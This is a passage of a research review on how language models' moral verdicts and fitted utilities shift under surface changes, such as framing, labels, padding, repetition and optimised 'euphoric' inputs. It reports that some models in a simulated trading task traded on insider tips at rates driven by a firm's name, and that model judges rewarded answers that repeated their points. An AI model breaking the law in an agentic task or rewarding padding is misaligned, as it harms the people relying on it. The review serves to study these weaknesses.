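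The persuasion edits are a cleaner test of framing. Each added or replaced a sentence in which the narrator commented on the conflict, such as by admitting to similar past behaviour or reporting that friends took their side. These edits flipped 10.8% of verdicts. Telling the model that other people blamed the narrator had the largest effect, raising the share of verdicts against the narrator by 4.3 percentage points. Having the narrator insist on their innocence backfired, raising that share by 1.9 points.

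In one post, a man questions his girlfriend's choice to drink caffeinated tea, which makes her anxious, and asks whether he was wrong to do so. Three of the four models found no one at fault. When "I don't think I did anything wrong here" replaced his closing question, three of the four blamed him. His actions were the same in both versions, but a person might also judge him more harshly for being so sure of himself. It is therefore unclear whether the new verdict is a mistake, whereas a verdict that changed because of an irrelevant remark about the weather would be one.

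Framing can have a larger average effect. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) describes a test of five model families on three sets of questions, including everyday dilemmas and a task about whom to save. The researchers compared the plain prompt for each scenario with two matched versions, one with a short cue favouring option A and the other with a short cue favouring option B. The cues shifted the models' choices by 12 to 18 percentage points on average. Some cues pushed the models away from the option they were meant to support, as the narrator's self-defence did in the Reddit study.

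Testing a model with cues in both directions can reveal an imbalance that a neutral prompt hides. In the rescue task and a set of questions about stereotypes, models reacted more strongly to a cue in one direction than in the other in about 40% of the cases where they had seemed neutral. Reasoning before answering made the models less responsive to emotional appeals and to the user's stated preference, but more responsive to worked examples in the prompt.

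### Changing how the question is asked

Changing the task format gives a model no new moral information, because the dilemma stays the same. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested three such changes: asking for the explanation before the verdict, moving the instructions into the system prompt (a message that developers place ahead of the user's), and removing the instructions so that the model saw only the post. On unedited posts, asking for the explanation first flipped 22.8% of verdicts, and moving the instructions flipped 22.5%. The effect varied widely between models. Moving the instructions flipped 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts but 11% of Claude's, although each of these two rates comes from only 100 posts.

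When the models received the post without the usual instructions, 55% of their verdicts changed. They blamed the narrator in only 9.2% of cases, compared with 38.2% with the instructions, and often gave practical advice with no verdict. Some of these changes may be classification errors, because another model sorted the free-form replies into the five categories. On a small test sample, that model agreed with one human rater only 47.5% of the time and with the other only 55.9%, while the two raters agreed with each other 67.8% of the time.

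According to the paper's abstract, agreement between the structured formats, which kept the instructions, was only 67.6%. The appendix gives somewhat higher averages for individual models, from 70.8% to 77.6%. The paper concludes that task format matters more than any change to the story, but the two sets of tests used different mixtures of dilemmas. The format tests used equal numbers of posts from each of four verdicts, so about a quarter blamed the other party. That verdict is very stable, and it accounts for 55.6% of the full collection. The format tests therefore had a much larger share of fragile cases, and the same format changes would probably have flipped fewer verdicts in the full collection.

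Reasoning made verdicts only slightly more consistent when the instructions were moved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict in all three structured formats 69.2% of the time with extended thinking and 67.8% without it. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 did so 61.3% of the time, compared with 58.6% for V3.

The labels on the options can change a model's choice. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, re-examined an experiment in which Kazuhiro Takemoto asked models what a self-driving car should do when its brakes fail. In a typical question, the car can drive on and kill three elderly people crossing on a red signal, or swerve into a barrier and kill its three passengers. Takemoto labelled the options "Case 1" and "Case 2". Oh and Demberg changed these labels to "(A)" and "(B)" in 50,000 questions and counted how many answers changed.

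| Model | Answers changed by the new labels | Same answer in all 16 prompt versions |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMa2-7B | 53.2% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 38.3% | 0.01% |
| LLaMa3-8B | 36.4% | 1.28% |
| LLaMa3.1-70B | 19.8% | 12.61% |

A model that guessed at random each time would change about half its answers, so LLaMa2-7B's result is no better than guessing. The 16 versions in the last column also include other small changes, such as swapping the order of the options or ending the instructions with a question mark. Oh and Demberg sampled the answers with some randomness and did not report how many changed when they repeated the original prompt, so an unknown part of these rates is due to noise.

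The small models often chose a label largely regardless of the option it stood for. With the new labels, LLaMa2-7B nearly always picked "(B)" or gave no valid answer. In the original experiment, saving the larger group, saving pets over humans and saving the old over the young were each Case 1 in three quarters of the relevant questions. A model that always answered "Case 1" would therefore have appeared to hold all three preferences. For the table above, Oh and Demberg generated new questions in which each kind of option was equally likely to come first.

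In a control test, one option killed the pedestrians and the other spared them at no cost. LLaMa3.1-70B chose correctly 99.7% of the time with the old labels and 97.7% with the new ones, while LLaMa2-7B fell from 90.9% to 53.0%. The larger model could clearly follow the format, and the labels affected its answers mainly when the choice was hard. When the two options differed in only one respect, its answers were most stable if one option saved more people or saved humans instead of pets, and least stable if the only difference was between men and women. Most people would see no reason to choose either sex, so an irrelevant feature can more easily affect the answer. These models are now old, and the experiment is better evidence of how a test can go wrong than of how a current model would answer.

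### Longer answers from the model

In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) varied the length of the answer instead of the scenario. They compared the values that models expressed in short and long answers to the same 1,360 everyday dilemmas. Each dilemma had two possible actions and a list of the values behind each action. For example, keeping an illness private might reflect privacy and independence, while disclosing it might reflect honesty and courage. The models came from five families and had 7 to 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

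For the short answers, a model chose an action. Nair and Wang inferred the strength of each value from these choices with TrueSkill, a method for rating individual players in team games. A value's rating rises when the model chooses the action associated with it. For the long answers, the model had to write 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with those that reflected its own preferences. GPT-4o identified the values in each argument, and values that tended to appear earlier counted as stronger.

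The two rankings of values were only weakly correlated. Rankings based on 5 arguments differed noticeably from those based on 10 or 20, which were closer to each other. Training the models to follow instructions and human preferences made them somewhat more consistent, though not in every setting.

This test changed the task format and kept the dilemmas the same. It also compares two quite different measurements, since a model could choose an action for one reason but mention another first because it is easier to explain. For this section, the result suggests only that a ranking of values from one-word answers may not match what the same model writes at length. It does not show that a longer scenario would change the model's choice.

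### Finding what matters among irrelevant details

To ignore padding, a model has to recognise which details are relevant. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) tested this skill in *Discerning What Matters* with six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The models and a group of ordinary people read short scenarios, listed the morally relevant features, explained why they mattered and reached a conclusion. Other people then compared the responses in pairs, without choosing a verdict themselves, and the researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model to these comparisons.

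In Kilov and colleagues' first experiment, which used 12 scenarios from published collections, four of the six models beat the human responses at identifying relevant features. The second experiment used 12 new scenarios based on unpublished narratives. These included irrelevant details, and GPT-4o had removed morally loaded words that might point to the important parts. No model beat the human responses at identifying relevant features in these scenarios, and three did significantly worse. Claude's score went from 0.14 above the human responses to 0.35 below them. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, its chance of winning a comparison with a human response fell from about 53% to 41%.

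That is a moderate drop, and irrelevant details are only one possible cause. The first set of scenarios may have been in the models' training data, while the second set was new and also lacked the loaded words. Kilov and colleagues did not test each scenario both with and without the details, so their experiment does not measure the effect of surface features or a flip rate. In the second experiment, the models' overall conclusions did not differ significantly from the human ones, so a model that lists the wrong features may still reach a sensible verdict.

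### When the model has to act

Surface changes had much larger effects in an experiment that measured models' actions. Researchers had seven models each act as the trading agent for a simulated firm close to bankruptcy. A colleague passed on a confidential tip about a merger, and the model had to decide whether to buy the stock illegally. The researchers wrote 36 variations of this scenario, changing names, punctuation, layout or wording, and ran each 300 times.

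In every variation, GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B and Claude 4 Sonnet refused to break the law. The other four models were far less consistent. Llama 3.3 70B traded illegally in 43.0% of runs when the firm was called Meridian Partners and in 88.3% when it was called Phoenix Asset Management. Across all variations, its highest and lowest rates differed by 88.7 percentage points. Repeating the original scenario in six batches of 300 runs produced a much smaller spread, so chance does not explain the difference.

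Changing the firm's name is purely a surface edit. The full rewrites are less clearly so, because they also altered small facts, such as how far the stock had fallen, and could have made the tip sound more or less tempting. Changes in wording had the largest effect across the four models.

These results are not directly comparable with the 7.5% in the Reddit study. The trading experiment used a single scenario, in which the four models were often undecided, while the Reddit study averaged over thousands of dilemmas, most of them fairly clear to the models. A verdict also differs from a decision to trade. A model might consistently call insider trading wrong and still do it under some firm names, and testing only its verdicts would miss this.

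The three models that always refused may also be sensitive to wording, because a strong tendency to refuse insider trading could hide a small effect. Detecting such an effect would require a scenario in which those models sometimes accept and sometimes refuse.

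## Preferences between outcomes, and text optimised to be preferred

Verdicts on dilemmas don't show how a model would rank outcomes of very different kinds, such as a free kayak and a fall in world poverty. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) had models choose between pairs of such outcomes and used the choices to place them all on a single scale. Hendrycks, a member of the group, had earlier helped train the ETHICS models to output utilities using people's rankings, whereas this study inferred the utilities of general models from the models' own choices.

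### Fitting utilities to forced choices

The researchers wrote 500 short outcomes, ranging from receiving 10 dollars to an asteroid devastating the Earth. In each prompt, they gave the model two outcomes, asked which implied state of the world it would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. In most experiments they asked each question ten times, with some randomness in the output, and also swapped the order of the two outcomes. The result for each pair is therefore a probability that the model chooses one outcome over the other.

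Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, too many to test cheaply, so the researchers concentrated on pairs with similar estimated utilities and few comparisons so far. They then fitted a Thurstonian model, a relative of Bradley-Terry in which each outcome has a mean utility μ and a variance σ². The probability that a language model prefers x to y is

$$P(x \text{ preferred to } y) = \Phi(z), \qquad z = \frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}$$

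Here Φ turns any number into a probability, much as the sigmoid does. Suppose x's mean is 0.6 higher than y's. If both variances are 0.5, the model prefers x 73% of the time. If both are 2, it prefers x only 62% of the time. A change in wording could therefore make choices less reliable without changing the means.

The larger models had quite consistent preferences. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this, along with the good fit of the utilities, as evidence that value systems emerge in language models as they grow. But consistent preferences can depend on surface features. A model that always chose the longer description would never produce a cycle, and its utilities could simply be word counts.

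When a model had no clear preference, the order of the options often decided its answer. GPT-4o tended to pick "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B". Averaging over both orders turned this into a 50–50 preference, and the utilities then predicted unseen choices much better. The researchers conclude that models use a fixed letter to express indifference. An ordinary bias towards one position would look much the same when two utilities are close, but averaging removes the problem in either case. Averaging would not remove an effect of length, because swapping the options doesn't change which description is longer.

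### Five changes to the question

Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini survived changes to the surface of the question:

- **Language:** they compared English with Arabic, Chinese, French, Korean, Russian and Spanish.
- **Syntax:** they altered capital letters, punctuation and spacing, and added typing errors.
- **Framing:** they asked the same question in different words, such as which option the model would select.
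- **Option labels:** they replaced A and B with pairs such as Red and Blue, or 1 and 2.
- **Software context:** they placed the question after a long software-engineering task that had nothing to do with the outcomes.

The paper fits utilities to each version and calculates the Pearson correlation between the mean utilities, which is 1 if the two sets fall on a rising straight line when plotted against each other and 0 if they have no linear relationship. It plots the correlations as heatmaps and describes the agreement as strong or stable in all five checks. As a baseline, it includes random utilities on the same scale, about -3 to 3.

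Random utilities are an easy baseline to beat, because unrelated numbers have a correlation of about zero on average. Two other results in the paper are more useful for judging what counts as a high correlation. Changing only the amount of randomness in the output left correlations above 0.99. When a model answered as various American politicians, its utilities as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while its utilities as Sanders and as Donald Trump had a correlation of 0.13. Two people with similar politics might therefore have a correlation of 0.98 and still disagree strongly about a few things.

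Of the five checks, the one that adds software context is the most similar to padding. In one version, the researchers measured the utilities of seven outcomes at ten points as they revealed more of the software task. The paper describes the drift as minimal, with slopes between -0.06 and 0.07 for GPT-4o-mini. If those slopes are per step, the steepest adds up to about 0.6 from the first point to the last, which is small on a six-point scale but enough to reorder outcomes with similar utilities.

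All five checks changed the whole question, so any effect that raised both outcomes' utilities equally would have cancelled out. Testing whether padding makes an outcome look better would have required lengthening only one of the two outcomes.

### How a high correlation can hide large errors

Suppose 500 outcomes have utilities with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Rewording leaves 495 of them unchanged but raises five average outcomes by 2 points each. The changes have a variance of about 0.04, so the new utilities have a variance of 1.04, and the correlation between old and new is

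$$r = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1.04}} \approx 0.98$$

But if the utilities follow a bell curve, each of the five outcomes has moved from the middle of the ranking into the top twenty. A correlation of 0.98 is good enough for judging whether the ranking as a whole is stable, but anyone relying on one of those five utilities would be badly misled, and the correlation doesn't show which five they are. It would be useful for any such check to report the largest individual changes too.

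Small errors can also grow when researchers convert utilities into something else. Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They obtained such exchange rates by fitting a curve to the utility of N lives from each country:

$$U(N) = a \ln N + b$$

If a surface feature raises b by δ for one country, the number of lives needed to reach a given utility falls by a factor of e^(δ/a). With an invented slope a of 0.5, a shift of 0.8 makes each life from that country appear about five times as valuable. The outcomes in these comparisons were short and similar in structure, so there is no particular reason to think length caused GPT-4o's exchange rates. But a ten-to-one exchange rate can correspond to a fairly modest difference in utility.

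### Optimised text and images

The 500 outcomes were ordinary sentences, not written to exploit a model's weaknesses. Ren, Li and colleagues later searched for inputs that a model would prefer as strongly as possible, which they call euphorics (*AI Wellbeing*, Center for AI Safety, 2026). This is a much harsher test of a value judgment because the search keeps whatever raises the score, including features that people would consider irrelevant.

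For Qwen 2.5 72B, an open model from Alibaba, the search produced a description of a pleasant afternoon with sunlight through leaves, children's laughter, fresh bread, friends and a cup of tea, followed by a string of words for contentment. According to the Center for AI Safety's project page, models chose such text over saving a human life in contrived settings. The center's newsletter says they also preferred inputs about cozy afternoons to curing cancer. Neither source reports how strong these preferences were.

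*AI "Euphorics" Experiments* (2026), a detailed walk-through of the paper, describes a joint ranking of 644 text descriptions and 30 images. Images optimised to be preferred ranked above 97% to 100% of the texts, including "cancer is cured" and "world hunger ends". Images optimised in the opposite direction ranked below 99% of the texts, including one about an asteroid destroying the Earth. The preferred images look like coloured static to a person, but the models described them as kittens, baby pandas, smiling faces and gardens.

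The researchers also let three models choose repeatedly between four unlabelled options, each of which led to a different kind of image. Over 100 rounds, Qwen 2.5 VL 32B chose the option that led to an optimised image 61% of the time, Qwen 3 VL 32B 78% and Qwen 2.5 VL 72B 82%, compared with 25% expected by chance. The optimised images did not meaningfully reduce the models' scores on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding, so they did not simply confuse the models. An image optimised for one model had little or no effect on another.

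### What the cozy afternoon has that the cure lacks

The optimised text for Qwen 2.5 72B is 60 words long, and "cancer is cured" is three. The optimised text contains eight pleasant details, such as the bread and the tea, followed by 13 words or phrases about feeling content. It also repeats itself, using both "peaceful" and "at peace", and "warm" and "loved" twice each. Because the two texts differ in length, repetition and number of pleasant details, the result cannot show which of these the model responded to. Neither the project page nor the walk-through describes a control for any of the three.

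A general bias towards long text does not explain this on its own, because the project page also prints an even longer text, of 92 words, that the researchers optimised to be as unattractive as possible to Llama 3.3 70B. It describes endless suffering and uses "infinite" or "infinitely" four times. Length therefore seems to go with extreme scores in both directions, as one would expect if a model adds up the good or bad things a text mentions. Repetition could contribute in the same way, if the model counts a second mention of peace as more peace.

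A model can be right to add up pleasant details, since fresh bread and the company of friends are better than fresh bread alone. But it would be wrong to ignore what a shorter text implies. A cure for cancer, for example, would give millions of people more afternoons with their families, even if the description doesn't mention this. A model that gave too little weight to unstated consequences would undervalue important outcomes when they are described briefly.

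A fair comparison would give both options the same length and a similar number of details. One version could expand the cure to 60 words, about patients going home and children keeping their parents, and another could cut the afternoon to three words. Researchers could also replace the 13 closing phrases with neutral words, or with 13 copies of "happy". If the afternoon still beat the cure in all these versions, length and detail would be poor explanations for the preference.

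Some of the optimised text may not have described anything recognisable. *When Will Enough Be Enough?* (The Posthumanist, 2026), a commentary on the paper, reports that the idyllic scenes came from a search limited to plausible events, and that without this limit the preferred text "didn't look human at all". If this is right, the pleasant afternoon partly reflects the researchers' restriction, and the unrestricted results resemble the meaningless answers that score well with reward models.

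### A preference, an error or a performance

One interpretation is that these models really do prefer the optimised inputs. The search for these inputs used only choices between pairs, but the inputs also raised the models' self-rated happiness from 5.3 to 6.5 on a seven-point scale and made their open-ended writing more positive. Ren told Fortune (2026) that this "points to the construct of wellbeing as a robust one". The repeated-choice experiment also supports this interpretation, since the models returned to the images without being asked to rate them.

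An error could also produce this pattern. Researchers have known since 2013 that small, carefully chosen changes to an image can make a computer vision model misclassify it. If a model mistakes static for a basket of kittens, its ratings, writing and later choices will all reflect that mistake. Agreement between these measures is good evidence against a fault in one of them, but not against a misreading of the image that affects them all. The images don't transfer between models, which fits this explanation well but is also compatible with models having different preferences.

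Misreading is a less natural explanation for the text, because people and models can both read it. If the models are making an error, it is more likely in how they weigh a long list of small pleasures against a short statement of a large benefit.

The questions may also not measure preferences, or at least not the kind the researchers had in mind. In *Do bots feel bad?*, Williams (2026) examines the evidence that language models have states with the functional role of pleasure and displeasure. In the main experiments of *AI Wellbeing*, the researchers gave the model transcripts of two conversations, formatted as if it had taken part in them, and asked which experience had made it happier. Williams argues that such tests do not distinguish a pleasant state from a preference, a value judgment, an attribution of feelings to someone, or role-play. A model could choose a conversation about good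 exam results because it judges that conversation better, or because a cheerful assistant would be expected to choose it.

These possibilities have different consequences for robustness. If the answers are value judgments, the optimised inputs are evidence about how to distort value judgments, whether or not the model feels anything. If the answers are role-play, they may depend heavily on the character that the prompt suggests. Williams also notes that happiness ratings and pairwise choices had an average correlation of only 0.47 across 42 models. One measure therefore accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the other, so the two aren't interchangeable.

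### When preferred outcomes are used as incentives

*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) proposes checking whether several measures of a supposed state agree, and whether that state predicts behaviour outside the setting that produced it. The measures agree for the optimised images. Zhou and Ackerman's *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) ran a demanding version of the behavioural test on ordinary outcomes, examining whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer.

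Zhou and Ackerman first fitted Thurstonian utilities for seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. The outcomes were political policies and lives saved in different religions, countries or animal species. The utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices held back from the fitting. Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. If the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome from the top third of the model's ranking in one version of the task, and from the bottom third in the other. Three model judges compared the two entries without seeing the incentive.

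| Difference between the two prompts | Entry expected to win | How often it won | Clear effect (of 28 model–task combinations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-utility or low-utility outcome | High-utility | 51.2% | 0 |
| With or without an appeal for effort | With the appeal | 76.8% | 25 |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | "World-class" | 61.2% | 10 |

The models could write better entries when told to, so the lack of a utility effect does not mean that they were already doing their best or that the judges could not tell entries apart. However, part of the 76.8% may reflect length, because the appeal for effort made essays 17 words longer on average and failure reports 66 words longer, and the judges tended to favour longer entries.

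Plainly harmful outcomes did affect the work. Entries written for a harmful cause won only 40.5% of comparisons with entries that had no sponsor. In most cases, both the high- and low-utility outcomes were good, such as saving lives in one country or another, so the difference between them may have been too small to matter. The models may also have given little weight to an imaginary sponsor.

Other behaviour matches the utilities better. In *Utility Engineering*, the largest models chose their highest-utility option in more than 60% of open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire. In *AI Wellbeing*, models with a tool for ending conversations used it more often in conversations they rated as very negative. So fitted utilities seem to predict some choices but not effort. A text that a model prefers to saving a life in a forced choice may have little influence on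 its other behaviour. These studies did not test whether the optimised inputs would make a model write a better essay.

### Whether the number of lives matters

Robustness also requires that a model's choices respond to the stakes. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* by varying how many people an action would save and how many it would sacrifice. They used nine dilemmas with several variants of each, held the characters' other attributes fixed, and covered seven ratios, from one life saved for ten lost to ten saved for one lost.

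Six models received each dilemma as a short text, as an image of the scene with the text printed on it, and as a detailed caption of that image. Each model wrote its own caption, including the printed text, and then made its decision from the caption. Comparing decisions from the caption with decisions from the image separates the effect of extra description from the effect of seeing a picture.

With text, most models became more willing to act as the number of lives saved rose. The probability that Llama 3.2 90B would act rose from 0.1 at the worst ratio to 0.6 at the best, but with the image it stayed between 0.30 and 0.35. LLaVA-v1.6-34B, an older open model, rarely acted in the text version but almost always acted with the image, whatever the ratio.

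Rarely acting is defensible, since many people believe it is wrong to sacrifice one person even to save several others, but almost always acting, even when ten people die to save one, is hard to defend on any moral view. The models could transcribe the printed text with over 95% similarity, so poor reading is unlikely to explain the change. Larger size may help, as Qwen3-VL-32B was more consistent across the three forms than the 8-billion-parameter model in the same family.

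The caption results are the most relevant to padding. Judging by captions that Gemini wrote for the same images, a typical caption for these dilemmas is about 450 tokens long and describes the scenery as well as the choice. Yang and colleagues found that responses to captions largely followed those to the short text, so most models still responded to the number of lives despite several hundred tokens of description. This is encouraging evidence about scenarios, and it involves far more added text than the single sentence in the Reddit study. However, the curves average many dilemmas, so individual decisions may have changed in both directions. The captions also described both options together, so they could not show whether a longer description of one option would make it more attractive.

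## Ratings of statements and answers that are repeated

Padding often consists of repetition, which can take several forms:

- a doubled word, as in "a painful painful burn"
- restated content, as when an answer makes the same five points twice in different words
- repeated exposure, when a model reads the same statement several times, for example in successive posts on a news feed

Of these kinds of repetition, researchers have tested only doubled words on value judgments of scenarios, and only indirectly, in the ETHICS utility models, whose scores depended partly on ungrammatical repetition. They have tested restated content on answers to users, and repeated exposure on short statements, most of them factual. Different kinds of repetition may have opposite effects. A second mention of pain within a scenario could make it seem worse, while reading about the same injury for the fifth time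 could make it seem routine.

### How repetition affects people

In 1977, Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino had students rate 60 statements in each of three sessions, two weeks apart. The students gave repeated statements higher validity ratings, whether the statements were true or false. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. *CogBias* (2026), a paper on cognitive bias in language models, cites a meta-analysis in which the effect averaged half a standard deviation. The usual explanation is that a familiar statement is easier to process, and people mistake this ease for a sign of truth.

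The mere exposure effect, which Robert Zajonc described in 1968, is people's tendency to like things more as they become familiar, including things that cannot be true or false.

Repetition can also soften people's moral judgments. In *True and Moral by Repetition*, Mattavelli, Bianchi and colleagues (2024) showed people 20 positive stereotypes, such as "Italians are family-oriented", for two seconds each, and then asked about these and 20 new ones. One group of 90 rated the repeated stereotypes as slightly truer than the new ones, at 65.6 against 63.2 out of 100. Another 90 rated how wrong it would be to apply each stereotype to a new member of the group, and judged this slightly less wrong for the repeated stereotypes, at 42.1 against 44.2. One explanation is that people's emotional reaction to a wrong weakens each time they encounter it. Another is that people assume a familiar act is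 common, and therefore more acceptable. The difference in moral ratings is only about two points, but it is a human precedent for repetition changing a value judgment.

### Why researchers ask about more than truth

If a language model rates repeated statements as truer, it may be showing something like the illusory truth effect, or it may give higher numbers to any sentence it has already read. Truth ratings alone cannot distinguish these explanations, so researchers also ask the model how important, interesting and cheerful each statement is. An illusory truth effect should raise the truth ratings more than the others, while a general effect of familiarity should raise all of them.

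Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023) introduced this design in *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models*. They tested 1,000 people and 1,000 participants simulated by a version of GPT-3, using 100 statements they had written, such as "London is closer to New York than to Rome". Each participant rated 32 statements on one of the four attributes and then rated a second set of 32, half of which were repeated from the first. GPT-3 has no memory between prompts, so the researchers copied its first ratings into the second prompt.

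People and GPT-3 both gave a statement a higher truth rating if they had earlier rated it on a different attribute. For a statement in the middle of the six-point scale, the increase was 0.26 points for people and 0.54 for GPT-3. Ratings of interest, sentiment and importance did not shift significantly for either, so both seemed to show an illusory truth effect rather than a general increase in ratings from familiarity. The increase in truth ratings disappeared when the earlier rating had also been about truth. A simple explanation for GPT-3 is that its earlier truth rating was in the prompt, so it could repeat the same number.

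### Five appearances in a news feed

In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) tested four newer models on the same 100 statements: Gemma-3-4b, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-5-nano. Each model played a social media user and read five feeds of four posts. It could reshare a post, comment on it or ignore it, but had to reshare or comment on at least one per feed. One statement appeared in all five feeds, and the other 15 posts appeared once each.

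The model then rated the repeated statement and three new ones for one attribute on a scale from 1 to 7, with the feeds still in its context. The researchers made ten sets of feeds for each statement and ran each set three times. They tested the three open models at a low and a high setting for randomness, and collected 336,000 ratings in total.

They first fitted a line for each model and attribute:

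$$r' = r + \text{offset} + \text{tilt} \times (r - 4)$$

Here r is a statement's average rating before the model has seen it, and r′ is its average after five appearances. The offset is the change for a statement that starts at 4, the middle of the scale. The tilt shows whether statements with low or high initial ratings change more. For Gemma's truth ratings at the high randomness setting, the offset was 0.868 and the tilt was -0.365, so repetition mostly raised the ratings of doubtful claims. A statement that starts at 2 ("probably false") rises by 1.6 points, almost to "uncertain", while one that starts at 6 ("probably true") rises by only 0.1.

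A second regression, fitted to all the individual ratings, estimated the effect of repetition for each combination of model and attribute. It allowed for some statements and feeds receiving higher ratings in general. The table gives the average difference in rating between repeated and new statements.

| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
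| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.10 | -0.15 | -0.11 | -0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano | -0.04 (not significant) | 0.00 (not significant) | -0.26 | -0.08 |

Bouleimen and colleagues conclude that Gemma has an illusory truth effect, because its truth ratings rose more than its other ratings. They conclude that Qwen has a mere exposure effect, because all its ratings rose and importance rose more than truth. They describe Llama as having a small illusory truth effect and the opposite of a mere exposure effect, with lower ratings on the other attributes. GPT-5-nano showed neither effect, and it rated repeated statements as less interesting.

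These labels make the contrast between Gemma and Qwen look clearer than it is. Qwen's truth ratings rose slightly more than Gemma's. Gemma's truth ratings rose more than its importance ratings partly because they started lower. New statements averaged 3.8 for truth and 4.5 for importance, and repetition raised low ratings most. For a statement that starts at 4 on both scales, the first regression gives rises of 0.87 for truth and 0.88 for importance at the high randomness setting, and 0.92 and 0.82 at the low setting. Gemma's interest ratings rose much less, so its response was not uniform either, but it looks more like a mixture of the two effects than either one alone.

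Llama's pattern is also uncertain. At the high randomness setting alone, the drops in its importance and interest ratings were close to zero and not significant, though the drop in its sentiment ratings remained. The three runs of each set of feeds gave nearly identical ratings, so together they provided little more information than one run. Small effects, such as Llama's 0.10 on truth, are therefore less certain than the size of the dataset suggests.

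GPT-5-nano's average importance rating did not change, but its ratings of individual statements moved towards the middle. The offset was 0 and the tilt was -0.17, so a statement starting at 2 rose by about a third of a point and one starting at 6 fell by the same amount. Measurement error can produce a little of this movement, but probably not all of it.

The experiment compared statements that had appeared five times before the rating with statements that had not appeared, so it cannot separate the effect of repetition from the effect of seeing a statement once. The models had also responded to the repeated statements before rating them. In a sample conversation, the model ignored a claim about women with unusually rich colour vision three times, reshared it twice and then rated it "possibly true". A model that has just reshared a claim may rate it as truer to stay consistent with its earlier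 replies, rather than because the claim is familiar.

The surrounding posts also affected the ratings. Differences between sets of feeds accounted for about 25% of the variation, roughly as much as differences between the statements themselves, while repetition, attribute and model together accounted for only 6.4%.

### From truth ratings to value judgments

None of the four scales measures whether something is good, bad or right. The sentiment scale runs from "very sad" to "very cheerful", and a model can call a statement cheerful without approving of it. Importance is perhaps the closest to a value judgment, but harmful events can be as important as beneficial ones.

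The evidence closest to value judgments comes from ten statements that Bouleimen and colleagues class as opinions, including "Slavery is evil" and "Money can buy happiness". On these, Gemma's truth and importance ratings no longer rose with repetition, while its sentiment ratings still rose by 0.73. Qwen's ratings still rose on all four attributes, by 0.37 to 0.78. Llama's truth ratings fell by 0.25, although they had risen slightly over the full set. Ten statements are too few to support a firm conclusion, and the group also includes factual claims about a television plot and a Roman emperor. Still, the results give some reason to doubt that an effect on factual claims will carry over to opinions.

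A proper test would show models short scenarios in their feeds, zero to five times each, and then have them rate how wrong the conduct was. Higher ratings should mean worse conduct for some models and better conduct for others, so that a tendency to give familiar text higher numbers is not mistaken for a change in judgment. The study of stereotypes suggests that people would become slightly more lenient with repetition. Models trained on human writing might do the same, but the four patterns in the table make it hard to predict what any particular model would do.

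### Repeated claims against more credible sources

Repeating a claim can also change which of two conflicting claims a model accepts. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models two tables about the same fictional person, place or thing. The tables disagreed on one detail, such as a date of birth. When one table came from a government agency and the other from a social media user, models generally favoured the government's version. The researchers then added a second copy of the social media table.

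Adding a second copy of the text reversed the preference in all 13 models, even though both copies came from the same user. The probability of choosing an answer shifted by 30 percentage points on average. Attributing the second copy to a different user produced a shift of 34 points, but when a single table named both users as its sources, the shift was 6 points. The models were therefore responding mainly to the second copy and hardly at all to the additional source, although only the additional source could count as new evidence.

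Telling the models that simple repetition should not influence their choice helped, but usually not enough to restore the original preference. Schuster and colleagues got better results by training Gemma-3-4B to give the same probabilities when a table appeared twice as the original model had given when each table appeared once. In tests that compared a table from a government source with a table that had no source, this training and a prompt about credibility cut the effect of repetition from 45.9 points to 9.6. When neither table was repeated, the model's preference for the government source, which the method was meant to preserve, also fell from 29.6 points to 21.5.

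The questions were all factual, and the researchers deliberately left out matters of sentiment or preference. But the study shows that a model can treat a copy as additional support. A model weighing reasons for and against an action could make the same mistake if one reason appeared twice, but that would need to be tested separately.

### Answers that make every point twice

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known test of restated content in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They took 23 model answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, and inserted the rephrased items before the original ones, so a list of five items became a list of ten. A judge failed if it rated the longer answer above the original.

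Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 21 of the 23 answers (91.3%), and GPT-4 failed on two (8.7%). The gap is far too large to be due to chance, but GPT-4's true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 28%.

As a check, Zheng and colleagues gave the judges two identical answers, and the judges always returned a tie. This rules out random choices between identical texts, but the judges may still have preferred GPT-4's phrasing. Comparing the original list with the rephrased list alone would have separated the effect of the new wording from the effect of repetition.

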